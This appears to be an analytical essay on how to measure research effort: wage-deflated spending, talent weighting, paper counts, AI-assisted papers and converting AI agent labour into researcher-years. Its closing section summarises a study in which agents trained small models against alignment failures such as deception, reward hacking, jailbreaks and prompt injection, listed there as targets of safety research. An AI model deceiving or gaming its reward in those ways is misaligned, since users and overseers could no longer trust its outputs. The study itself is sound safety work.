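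Firms can also change what they call research. The United States has had a tax credit for research since 1981, which gives companies a reason to classify more of their work as research. A company with $100 million of recorded R&D that reclassifies $20 million of routine engineering as R&D raises its measured effort by 20% without doing any more research. Listed companies may also adjust their reported R&D to please investors. To guard against this, Bloom and colleagues analyzed firms using mandatory government surveys as well as company accounts. The surveys include private firms and count scientists and engineers directly, and officials check large firms' answers against tax records. But these checks help little if the tax rules themselves have widened the definition of research.

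Relabelling is unlikely to account for the largest increases. If chip firms in 1971 had recorded only half of their research, and later firms recorded all of it, the 18-fold rise would shrink to ninefold. Relabelling could explain the whole rise only if the early firms had left out 94% of their research. But it could explain most of the increase in a field whose budget has only doubled in ten years.

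Applying American wages to foreign firms causes a different error. If engineers in another country earn $50,000 and the American reference wage is $100,000, a $100 million budget pays for 2,000 engineers there, but dividing by the American wage gives only 1,000. The method therefore understates growth in the number of researchers when research moves from high-wage countries to low-wage ones. It overstates growth when wages in a low-wage country catch up, because the budget rises partly to pay the same engineers more. A fixed wage gap would not distort growth within that country. Using each country's own wage removes these errors, but treats an hour of work as equal everywhere.

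### Laboratories that buy computing

Dividing research spending by researchers' wages works least well for spending on computing, which is now a large expense for AI laboratories. The model behind this method treats research spending as a quantity of ordinary goods, which become cheaper relative to wages at about the pace of general progress, but computation has become cheaper much faster.

If the invented laboratory spent its entire $700 million annual budget for equipment and computing on computing alone, the spending would count as 3,500 effective researchers in the first year. Suppose the budget then stayed the same for five years, while the reference wage rose by 4% a year and the price of computation halved every two years. The budget would then count as about 2,900 effective researchers, 18% fewer, although it would buy 5.7 times as much computation. If a chip shortage pushed prices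 up instead, the laboratory could double its computing budget and add 3,500 effective researchers without running any more experiments.

On Clancy's reading, the number of effective researchers is meant to show how much of an economy's capacity goes into research. This partly justifies including $700 million of computing in the total, since it uses resources that could have paid people. A funder deciding between salaries and chips needs that comparison, but someone estimating how much work has already gone into a problem without solving it needs to know what the money bought. For that purpose, it is better to divide only the pay by a wage and record the computation separately, in this case as 1,500 effective researchers and a quantity of computing. The single total is reliable for comparing two periods or two fields only when they spend similar shares on equipment and equipment prices have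 moved roughly in line with wages.

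## Weighting researchers by talent

Dividing research spending by a reference wage gives better-paid researchers more weight, but pay may understate how much researchers differ in productivity. In 1957 William Shockley studied publication records at American laboratories and found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He estimated that a researcher had to produce 30–50% more to earn 10% more. If a few people produce most of the results, weighting researchers by productivity would measure effort better than a headcount does.

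### How unequal research output is

Alfred Lotka, a mathematician and statistician, made the first well-known count of papers per author in 1926. He tallied papers listed in *Chemical Abstracts* by chemists whose names began with A or B, and papers by a smaller group of physicists. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so four times as many people had written one paper as had written two. Under this rule, 61% of authors write a single paper, 15% write two, and about 6% write more than ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the authors with more than ten produce 44% of the literature.

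Lotka found his exponent by fitting a straight line to a log-log plot, a method that later statisticians found unreliable, as *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) points out. The exponent also differs between fields. For papers on artificial intelligence, *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) estimates 2.84 instead of 2. With that exponent, 81% of authors write only one paper, and those with more than ten produce about 8% of the literature.

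In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. That would be 10 people in a field of 100, but only 100 in a field of 10,000. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) describes this rule as a consequence of Lotka's, but it follows only if someone in the field of 10,000 has written about 6,000 papers. Lotka's rule predicts about one author with 78 papers in a field that size. If that is the most anyone has written, half the papers come from about 860 people. Wolfgang Glänzel and András Schubert found a distribution that does satisfy the square-root rule. In 1988, however, Paul Nicholls tested the rule on real publication counts and found that it fitted badly.

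Shockley's data followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output has a bell-shaped curve. He suggested that this happens because a scientist's output depends on several abilities multiplied together. To publish, a scientist must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. Someone 50% better at each of these eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

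More recent data show that inventors' incomes are also very unequal. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1% collected over 22% of all inventors' income. But top performers are not this extreme in every occupation. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, fitted several distributions to 229 samples of individual output from many kinds of work. In three quarters of the samples, a distribution with an exponential tail fit best, which makes huge outputs rarer than under a power law or a lognormal. They associate this shape with people who add to their output at different steady rates, and the lognormal with people whose early lead multiplies.

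### Building a weighted count

To build a talent-weighted count, one multiplies each person's research time by a weight and adds up the results:

talent-weighted effort = sum of (researcher-years × weight)

The weight is a person's expected output per year divided by the average for a reference group, so an average member of that group counts as 1. If output is lognormal, one number, σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm, determines how unequal the weights are. The top fraction q of researchers then supply

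share of output = Φ(σ − k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction q begins. For the top tenth, k is 1.28. When σ is 1, their share is Φ(−0.28), or 39%, and when σ is 1.5, it is Φ(0.22), or 59%.

| σ | Top 1% | Top 10% | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 59% | 7% |

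Shockley's fifty-fold gap is about what we would expect between the top and bottom 2.5% of researchers if σ is 1. Matching the income share that Bell and colleagues found would require a σ of about 1.55, although inventors' incomes also depend on their contracts and the market for their inventions.

In a field of 100 researchers with a σ of 1, the top ten supply 39% of the output, so their average weight is 3.9. The other ninety supply 61%, so their average weight is 0.68. A project that employs the top ten for a year receives 39 units of effort, as much as one that employs 57 of the others, although counting heads would give only 10 researcher-years.

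This sum assumes that enough ordinary researchers can replace an outstanding one. That is reasonable for running experiments or checking many cases. It is much less plausible for a problem that depends on one difficult idea, because 57 people who would each miss the idea alone may also miss it together. For such a problem, the count should perhaps include only researchers with some chance of having the idea, but few people could identify them in advance.

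### Luck and reputation

Weighting people by past output treats the whole difference between their records as a difference in ability, but some of it is luck. Some can also come from cumulative advantage, in which people who have already succeeded are more likely to succeed again. De Solla Price showed in 1976 that this process can produce distributions like Lotka's. In a simple version, two equally able scientists start with one success each, and each new success goes to one of them with a probability equal to her share of the successes so far. After many rounds, there is a 50% chance that one will have at least three times as many successes as the other. Weighting them by their records would then give her at least three times the weight, even though they are equally able.

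Joint papers add to the problem because Lotka credited each one only to its senior author. Suppose the head of a laboratory writes one paper a year with each of ten students and is always the senior author. Under Lotka's method, she would get credit for ten papers a year and the students for none. Splitting the credit equally would give her five papers and each student half a paper, and even that may overstate her share of the work.

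Roberta Sinatra and co-authors tried to separate ability from luck in 2016, using the citation records of scientists. Their model, which *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) also applies to films, music and books, treats the impact of a work as a product:

impact = Q × p

Here Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career, and p is luck, drawn afresh for each work from a distribution that everyone in the field shares. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating a scientist's Q:

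Q = exp(average of the logarithm of citations per paper − μ)

where μ is the average of the logarithm of p. Because the formula averages logarithms, one great success does not produce a high Q. If one scientist has four papers with 10 citations each, and another has three with 1 citation and one with 1,000, the second has 25 times as many citations in total. But the first has a Q nearly twice as high.

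Sinatra and co-authors found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) explains that the impact of scientists' best papers rose with the average impact of their other papers, not just with how many they published, and that differences in Q account for this. If everyone drew from the same distribution, those with the biggest hits would simply be the ones who had published most. Q also helped to predict the impact of later work.

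Two papers challenge this result. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* argues that a person's Q can rise for a time and then fall back, so a weight based on a whole career may be wrong for the years someone spent on a particular problem. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether differences in talent are needed to explain the data. It starts from a model in which scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of the references in them. The original model could not reproduce what Sinatra and co-authors had found, but an upgraded version could, without assuming any differences in ability. Scientists may still differ in ability, but a steady record of well-cited papers is weaker evidence of it than it seems, because citations attract more citations.

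Even if the model is right, Q is hard to estimate from a short record. If luck has a log standard deviation of 1 (an invented value), an estimate of Q from four papers is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, and an estimate from 100 papers is off by about 10%.

The remedy is to make researchers' weights less unequal than their output records. Suppose the logarithm of observed output has a σ of 1 and luck accounts for half of its variance. The σ of ability is then 0.71, and we should expect the ablest tenth to produce 28% of output instead of 39%. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reviews research on predictable differences in productivity and concludes that they are important but often oversold. A count of effort should use these predictable differences, because an able scientist's year of work should count the same whether or not the scientist was lucky.

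### When the weights matter

If the average talent in a field stays constant, whether high or low, weighting researchers by talent doesn't change the chance of success that Cotton-Barratt's formula gives. Weighting multiplies past effort, future effort and the upper limit by the same number, and the formula uses only their ratios.

The average talent weight does not cancel out when we use one field to estimate how much work a problem in another field needs. Suppose people solved an earlier problem with 5,000 researcher-years at an average weight of 2, and a newer problem has received 5,000 at an average weight of 0.5. The newer problem has had as many researcher-years as the earlier one needed, but a quarter of the weighted effort, 2,500 units against 10,000.

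The weighting also doesn't cancel out if newcomers are less able than existing researchers. In another invented example, a field has spent 10,000 researcher-years on a problem, at an average weight of 1, and the upper limit is 1,000,000 units. Another 10,000 researcher-years of the same quality would have a 15% chance of solving it. If the new work has an average weight of 0.7, it adds only 7,000 units, and the chance falls to ln 1.7 / ln 100, or 12%.

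For this reason Cotton-Barratt, in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, advises people to give some weight to talent when they count the resources going into a problem. He points out that doubling a field's budget would not buy twice as many equally good people. Ideally, he would use an elasticity, the percentage by which talent-weighted effort rises when the budget rises by 1%, but he does not suggest a value. If it were 0.8, doubling the budget would raise effort by 74%, and his estimate of $22 in benefits for each extra dollar spent on fusion would fall to about $18. That correction is small compared with the guesswork in his other inputs. It would be larger when measuring the growth of a field whose budget has increased a hundredfold, since its effort per year would be only 40 times the original level.

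### Falling ability in a growing profession

The best evidence that average talent falls as the number of researchers grows comes from Ekerdt and Wu. They now estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Their earlier estimate, using figures to 2017, was 49%.

Ekerdt and Wu cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from pay and career choices. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers in research rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the share with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%. If the additional graduates were less able than those who would have gone to college anyway, graduates' pay should have become more unequal, and it did. Ekerdt and Wu also followed individuals between 2010 and 2015. Those who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are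 less able than its average member.

Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. A smaller share of graduates went into research over time, which slightly raised researchers' average ability. The national figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one field expands. A newly fashionable field can recruit the best people from neighbouring fields, so its average ability may rise for a while as it grows.

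In their latest summary, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that research productivity per unit of ability has declined half as much as earlier studies found per researcher. "Half" is easiest to understand as a comparison of yearly rates. In the data to 2017, the number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year, while their average ability fell by about 1.2% a year. If economic growth was steady, progress per researcher fell by 2.6% a year and progress per unit of ability by 1.4%. Over 57 years, even the slower decline adds up to 55%, so falling average ability leaves a large drop in productivity unexplained.

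A fall in average ability also affects the count of effective researchers, because it lowers average pay, which is the divisor in that count. Ekerdt and Wu point out that the right divisor would be the wage for a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can calculate without first knowing how ability has changed.

The weakest part of Ekerdt and Wu's argument is the assumption that selection caused the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates. Technology or changes in taxes and bargaining could have widened pay differences between equally able people, in which case ability fell by less than they estimate. They check the strength of selection against earlier work by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee. Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that the extra pay from a degree would have been 32% higher if graduates' ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000, and Carneiro and Lee had estimated about 30%.

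Evidence that does not depend on pay also suggests that researchers' average ability has fallen. In a survey of young Americans that began in 1997, future scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. However, Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent result could partly reflect inexperience, especially if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute. Average ability has probably fallen substantially, but the figure of one half depends on a model of pay, so it is not a precise correction.

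### Circular weights

The weights have to come from a source independent of the problem whose difficulty one wants to estimate. Suppose 100 people work on a problem for ten years and fail, and someone concludes from this that they cannot have been very good and gives each of them a weight of 0.1. The 1,000 researcher-years then count as only 100 units. With an upper limit of 100,000 units, the estimated chance of success from one more year of average work rises from 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 690. The failure has made the problem look nearly seven times more promising, when it should have made it look harder.

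Solved problems can lead to the opposite mistake. If one of the 100 solves the problem and becomes famous for it, a count that weights her by her fame will record a large amount of effort. If a colleague had solved it a month earlier, the count would have given her a small weight for the same ten years of work.

Weights are safer when based on what researchers achieved on other problems before they began this one. But ability may not carry over from one kind of problem to another, and young researchers have little record to judge. In a field with many newcomers, equal weights may well be more accurate than weights based on two or three papers per researcher.

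## Counting papers as a measure of effort

Many fields have no record of payroll, budget or headcount, but there is nearly always a list of published papers, so people use papers to estimate how much work has gone into a problem. Because papers are a product of research, counting them is a fair measure of effort only if each one takes about the same amount of work.

There are still good reasons to count papers. Every paper has a date, and databases sort papers by subject, so anyone can count the papers published on a narrow topic in a given year. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, holds about 35 million records. Papers also record attempts that did not solve the problem, such as a proof of a special case or a trial of a drug that did not work. The alternatives are often worse. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*,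 note that university laboratories often keep no detailed accounts, and that companies' financial filings allow cost estimates for only about 18% of the drugs approved in the United States between 2009 and 2018.

### Publications and clinical trials in medicine

Bloom and colleagues counted papers because they could not easily find research spending by disease. They counted each year's PubMed papers with the subject heading for cancer, breast cancer or heart disease, then repeated the count with only the papers PubMed classed as clinical trials. They measured progress as the years of life saved by falling mortality, which they calculated by multiplying the disease's share of all deaths, the years of life lost when someone dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. They defined research productivity as years of life saved divided by the number of papers.

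| Disease and period | Papers counted | Growth in yearly papers | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | All | 3.5-fold | 1.2 |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | All | 5.9-fold | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | All | 5.1-fold | 5.3 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3 |

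For cancer as a whole, research productivity hardly fell or fell almost fivefold, depending on which papers one counts. It rose until the mid-1980s, then dropped from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one year by 2006.

Durvasula and colleagues argue that the trial counts are wrong because many papers that PubMed classes as trials only discuss trials, as literature reviews do. They trained language models to pick out papers that report a trial of a medicine in people, and found about 152,000 from 2010 to 2022, of which roughly 18% were probably misclassified. The yearly number of these papers stayed flat, while the number of other papers citing trials nearly doubled. This is a serious objection to using the PubMed label for the 2010s. But it does not show that the earlier growth was not real, because Bloom and colleagues' cancer figures stop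 in 2006 and their heart disease figures in 2011.

Papers also differ in cost. Durvasula and colleagues cite estimates that an average trial may cost upwards of $20 million and a systematic review at most about $150,000, yet each counts as one paper. In two samples of 100 papers citing trials, they found 30% more reviews in 2019 than in 2013 and almost the same number of observational studies. Counting a review as equal to a trial misstates the level of effort, and also distorts the trend when the share of reviews grows.

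Counting only trials avoids much of this, and the number of trials cannot increase quickly because they need patients. But if each trial had become more expensive, effort would have risen even if the count stayed flat. Durvasula and colleagues found no change in public grant money per trial paper. They distrust the drug industry's reports of rising costs, which outsiders cannot check.

### From papers to researcher-years

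Davidson used growth in AI papers as a proxy for growth in AI researchers. His sources suggested rates from 3% to 21% a year, and he preferred 11.4%, the average annual growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years, from the AI Index 2019. With his central assumptions, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 3.2% if the number of researchers grew by 3% a year to 7.9% with 11% growth and 11% with 21% growth.

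Growth in the number of papers is a good measure of growth in the number of researchers if papers per researcher stay constant, with each paper divided among its co-authors. In computer science this has been roughly true. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divided each computer science paper on the preprint server arXiv equally among its authors. Average output fell from 0.58 papers per author a year in 2010–2012 to 0.50 in 2023–2025, so the number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of papers. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, found the same for earlier decades. Davidson's figure may therefore slightly understate growth in the number of authors, although authors who spend only a few weeks on research may have become more common.

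Getting a number of researcher-years, and not just a growth rate, takes three further figures:

researcher-years = papers × (authors per paper / papers per author) × share of time

Here, papers per author is the total number of papers a year that carry a person's name, and the share of time is the fraction of a full-time year that an average author spends on this research. Dividing by papers per author avoids counting the same person several times.

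Li and colleagues' figures imply about 152,000 computer science papers on arXiv in 2025. In 2023–2025, a paper had 4.75 authors on average, and an author appeared on 2.36 papers a year. That implies 152,000 × 4.75 / 2.36, or about 306,000 authors, close to the 308,583 they counted for 2025. They don't report what share of the year an author spent on these papers. If it was 30%, which is purely an assumption, the papers took about 92,000 researcher-years in total, or 0.6 each. A problem with 500 such papers would have received about 300 researcher-years.

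The share of time is the weakest part of this estimate. The total would be 31,000 researcher-years at 10% and 153,000 at 50%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from about 20,000 people who published machine learning papers in 2019 and assumes 50,000 AI researchers. That is 2.5 researchers per author instead of 0.3 researcher-years, a more than eightfold difference. Both ratios could be defensible, since many authors do research only part-time and many researchers in companies never publish.

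The next table keeps the 152,000 papers and the assumed 30%, and changes the other two figures.

| Figures used | Authors per paper | Papers per author | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 4.75 | 2.36 | 92,000 |
| 2010–2012 | 2.64 | 1.54 | 78,000 |
| New team size, old papers per author | 4.75 | 1.54 | 141,000 |
| 2023–2025, with papers per author doubled (invented) | 4.75 | 4.72 | 46,000 |

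Using two old figures gives an estimate 15% too low, but updating only the team size makes it 53% too high. If people start to publish twice as much in teams of the same size, each paper represents half as much labour, so keeping the old conversion from papers to labour will double the estimated effort.

### Publishing incentives and split results

Universities and funders reward long publication lists, so researchers have a reason to split one project into several papers, a practice known as salami slicing. A constant amount of splitting distorts only the estimated level of effort, and converting papers to effort using the field's own number of papers per author corrects for it. If splitting increases over time, the estimated trend is wrong as well.

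Some figures suggest that output per researcher has grown. Junior evolutionary biologists employed at France's national research centre in 2015 had published almost twice as many articles as those employed in 2003. But Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, shows how such figures can mislead. He compared scientists at Western institutions in five fields who began publishing in 1996–1999 with those who began in 2011–2014. In their first ten years, the later group appeared on 22–46% more papers, but the papers had 39–62% more authors on average. When he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the first and last the largest shares, output per person had changed by between −9% and +8%. The only increase, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared when he varied the method.

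*Growth rates of modern science* (2020) cites a similar result from Fanelli and Larivière, who studied more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found no overall increase in how much scientists published.

This is the best evidence for counting papers. If credited output per person has not changed, a paper takes about as much labour as it used to. Researchers may still be splitting their results more finely, but then something else must be making each piece take longer. Life-science papers from 2013, for instance, had more figures and far more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. Leibel's main sample leaves out people who stopped publishing within ten years, and he excluded physics and mathematics, so the result may not hold there. Labour per paper could also have fallen despite this result if more papers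 now list authors who did little of the work, though Leibel knows of no evidence that this has happened.

### Changing labels and unreported failures

A count of papers depends on labels that librarians and authors can change. PubMed gave 19,937 papers the label "Clinical Trial" in 2005 and 7,518 in 2006, a 62% fall, apparently because the library had begun to use more specific labels such as "Randomized Controlled Trial". Bloom and colleagues' cancer series ends in 2006, so if their search missed the new labels, the series understates the growth in trials.

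Trial registries have a similar problem. In 2014, the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim posted 804 studies on the American registry, only 72 of which had started that year. Counting studies by posting date would make it look as if all 804 had started in 2014.

Coverage also changes. According to Li and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so part of arXiv's growth comes from existing researchers starting to use it. A search term that is too narrow makes the count too low, while changes in labels and coverage mainly distort the trend, in either direction. Running several searches for the same topic is an easy check.

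Paper counts underestimate effort because some failures are never written up. Even among registered trials, where the law often requires results, about 60% had not reported the required data by their deadline. Paper counts can still show how effort changes over time, but only if the unreported share stays constant. If a field published half of its attempts, and new journals for negative results raised this to 80%, measured effort would rise by 60% with no extra research. Measured effort can also fall without any drop in research when companies take over a field and publish less of their work.

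### Papers written with AI

Language models have made papers easier to write, which could undo the stability that Leibel found. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, searched 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024 for abstracts with signs of AI writing. After an author's first such abstract, their output rose relative to that of similar authors by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The increases were largest for researchers with Asian names, many of whom presumably find it hard to write in English. A single correction to paper counts would therefore not suit all countries.

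Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that the method produces a jump in output even if AI has no effect. By definition, the month before an author's first flagged abstract has no flagged abstracts, so the author tends to have posted little that month, and output then seems to rise. Renault and colleagues got the same pattern by flagging papers at random.

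Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that this bias exists but found smaller increases with methods that avoid it. Among authors who started using AI between early 2022 and early 2024, output rose 17–25% over that period. A comparison designed to understate the difference gave about 7%. AI may not have caused these increases, since ambitious authors may have adopted it sooner. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites Filimonovic and co-authors' estimates of increases of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024 for social and behavioural scientists, which have the same weakness.

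In computer science, average output per author hardly changed in the years up to 2025. Li and colleagues attribute 99% of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025 to growth in the number of authors, or 91% if only first authors get credit. But authors who were active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their credited output by 41%, while many newcomers, who averaged a third of a paper each, brought the average back down. If newcomers also spend less time on research, a paper now represents less labour than it used to, even though average output per author has held steady.

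Mathematics changed abruptly in 2026. Contaldi (2026) found that arXiv submissions outside computer science had run 17% above trend since December 2025, soon after the release of models that can work on their own for long periods. Submissions in mathematics doubled within a year. The number of mathematicians cannot have done the same, so last year's conversion would greatly overstate the growth in human effort. (The AI systems did some of the work, but that is labour of another kind.)

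These extra papers distort recent growth much more than the cumulative total. If a field's papers have always grown by 9% a year and the latest year comes in 17% above trend, adding up all its papers overstates the total by less than 2%. But growth in the latest year appears to be 27.5%, and dividing the latest count by that rate (the r/g shortcut) gives a total about 60% too low.

The share of papers with signs of AI writing cannot be used to correct a count of effort, because detectors do not measure the labour behind each paper. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its AI detector flagged 17.6% of a sample of proofs on arXiv in August 2026. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that another detector flagged 11.2% of publications in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025. That detector caught only 40% of the papers whose authors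 said they had used AI. A flagged paper may also be the result of years of laboratory work, with a model used only to polish the English.

Team sizes may be changing too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that the long decline in single-author papers stopped or reversed around 2022 in 23 of 26 fields. Both ratios in the conversion now have to be updated every year.

### When more papers make a problem look harder

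These errors matter more because the paper count is used to estimate difficulty. Suppose two fields have each spent 1,000 researcher-years on similar unsolved problems, but one has published 500 papers and the other 2,000. If someone counts each paper as one researcher-year and sets the upper limit at 1,000,000, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives one more researcher-year a 1 in 3,800 chance of success in the first field and 1 in 12,400 in the second. The correct figure for both is 1 in 6,900. The second problem looks less than a third as promising as the first only because its researchers published more.

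Durvasula and colleagues assume that health has improved at a steady rate since 2010. On that assumption, the productivity of medical research has stayed constant if effort is measured by counting trials, but has fallen by nearly half if effort is measured by counting the other papers that cite those trials. Many of those papers review existing results, which helps doctors but adds little to the search for new treatments.

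Paper counts can also understate effort, and this error is harder to notice than overstating it. When a field gets stuck, its researchers may have less to publish, and a year of work may yield half as many papers as before. Estimated effort then falls by half even though the researchers worked just as much, so the problem looks easier when people are finding it harder.

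## Counting computation and AI labour

Counting papers written with AI can overstate their authors' effort, but counting the authors' hours leaves out the AI's work. To count all the work on a problem, we have to include computation, which is both a research tool and a source of labour.

Computation is a tool when people use it to test their ideas. Much AI research consists of training a model in a new way to see whether it improves, so a researcher with a thousand chips can learn more in a year than one with ten. Davidson used the computation behind the largest AI system as one of his measures of effort. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments as separate inputs.

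Computation is labour when it runs agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own by reading, writing code and proposing experiments. If we left agents out, a problem that thousands of them had failed to solve would look almost untouched. This would matter most for problems that people hope to solve mainly with AI. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues for using AI to make AI systems safe because the job may need a lot of labour quickly, and the few people available work slowly.

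A single computing bill often covers both experiments and AI labour. Suppose a laboratory spends $600,000 on experiments and $400,000 on running agents (invented figures). Someone who converted the agents' work into researcher-years and then added the whole bill as equipment would count the $400,000 twice.

### Four ways to convert AI work into human effort

The simplest way to count AI labour is to add up the hours agents run and divide by a researcher's working hours, usually about 2,000 a year. Another is to divide the cost of running them by a researcher's pay. One can also estimate how long a person would have needed to produce the same output, or measure how much faster the whole research process goes with AI.

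Suppose five agents each run for 40 hours on part of a project. They cost $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150 an hour. These rates come from a study by Anthropic's fellows described below, and the other figures are invented. A researcher would have needed 60 hours for the same work. Using the agents, she spends 15 hours explaining the task and checking the results, and another 25 waiting for chips to run her own experiments, so the project ends only 20 hours sooner.

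| Method | Calculation | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run | 5 × 40 | 200 |
| Cost | 200 × $4 / $150 | 5.3 |
| Human time for the same output | estimate | 60 |
| Speed-up of the project | 60 − 15 − 25 | 20 |

The highest answer is nearly 38 times the lowest. Hours run and cost measure what goes into the work, and both can change when the work stays the same. Chips that run the same agents twice as fast halve the hours, and halving the price halves the cost. Human time measures the work produced, but somebody has to guess it, and the guess means little for work that no person could have done or would have bothered to do. The speed-up also depends on the rest of the project. With spare chips, for example, the same agents would have saved 45 hours.

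For estimating difficulty, the closest equivalent to a researcher-year is the time people would have needed to make the same attempts, including the failed ones, but this is also the hardest measure to determine. It makes sense to also record hours, cost and the model used, so that others can redo the conversion when they have a better rate.

### The Navier–Stokes tally

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that makes

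10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 / 2,000 = 440 years of full-time work

At $4 per agent-hour, the run would have cost $3.5 million, enough to pay one researcher $150 an hour for about 12 years. The $4 rate comes from a different company's agents on a different task, so the 12 years is a rough figure. The count can also be adjusted for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, 10,000 agents make progress only 1,000 times as fast as one, and the run counts as 44 researcher-years. If λ is 0.4, it counts as less than two. The right value of λ for agents could be quite different.

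An agent-year differs from a researcher-year, even if both contain 2,000 hours. Ten thousand agents may be copies of one model with the same knowledge and habits. Some may spend their time repeating or checking calculations that others have finished. A researcher who works on a problem for a year also remembers what she has tried, while many agents start each session afresh and rely on notes from earlier ones.

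The other two methods give no usable figure here. Mathematicians had not solved the problem by themselves, so we don't know how long they would have needed. We also don't know how much sooner the solution came because of the run, since others were already working on it.

The credit for the result is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 880,000 agent-hours leave out the work that produced the method. Either way, an estimate of the problem's difficulty should count all the earlier human effort as well as the final run.

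### Agents and researchers on the same alignment problems

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared agents with people on a much smaller scale, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They worked on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, and chose ten known failures:

- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief)
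- jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is scored)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room for improvement. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would fix the failure. Each one proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

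The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would get zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

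The 28 human researchers had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times, but the researchers could not see the results and improve on them.

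Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. On all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

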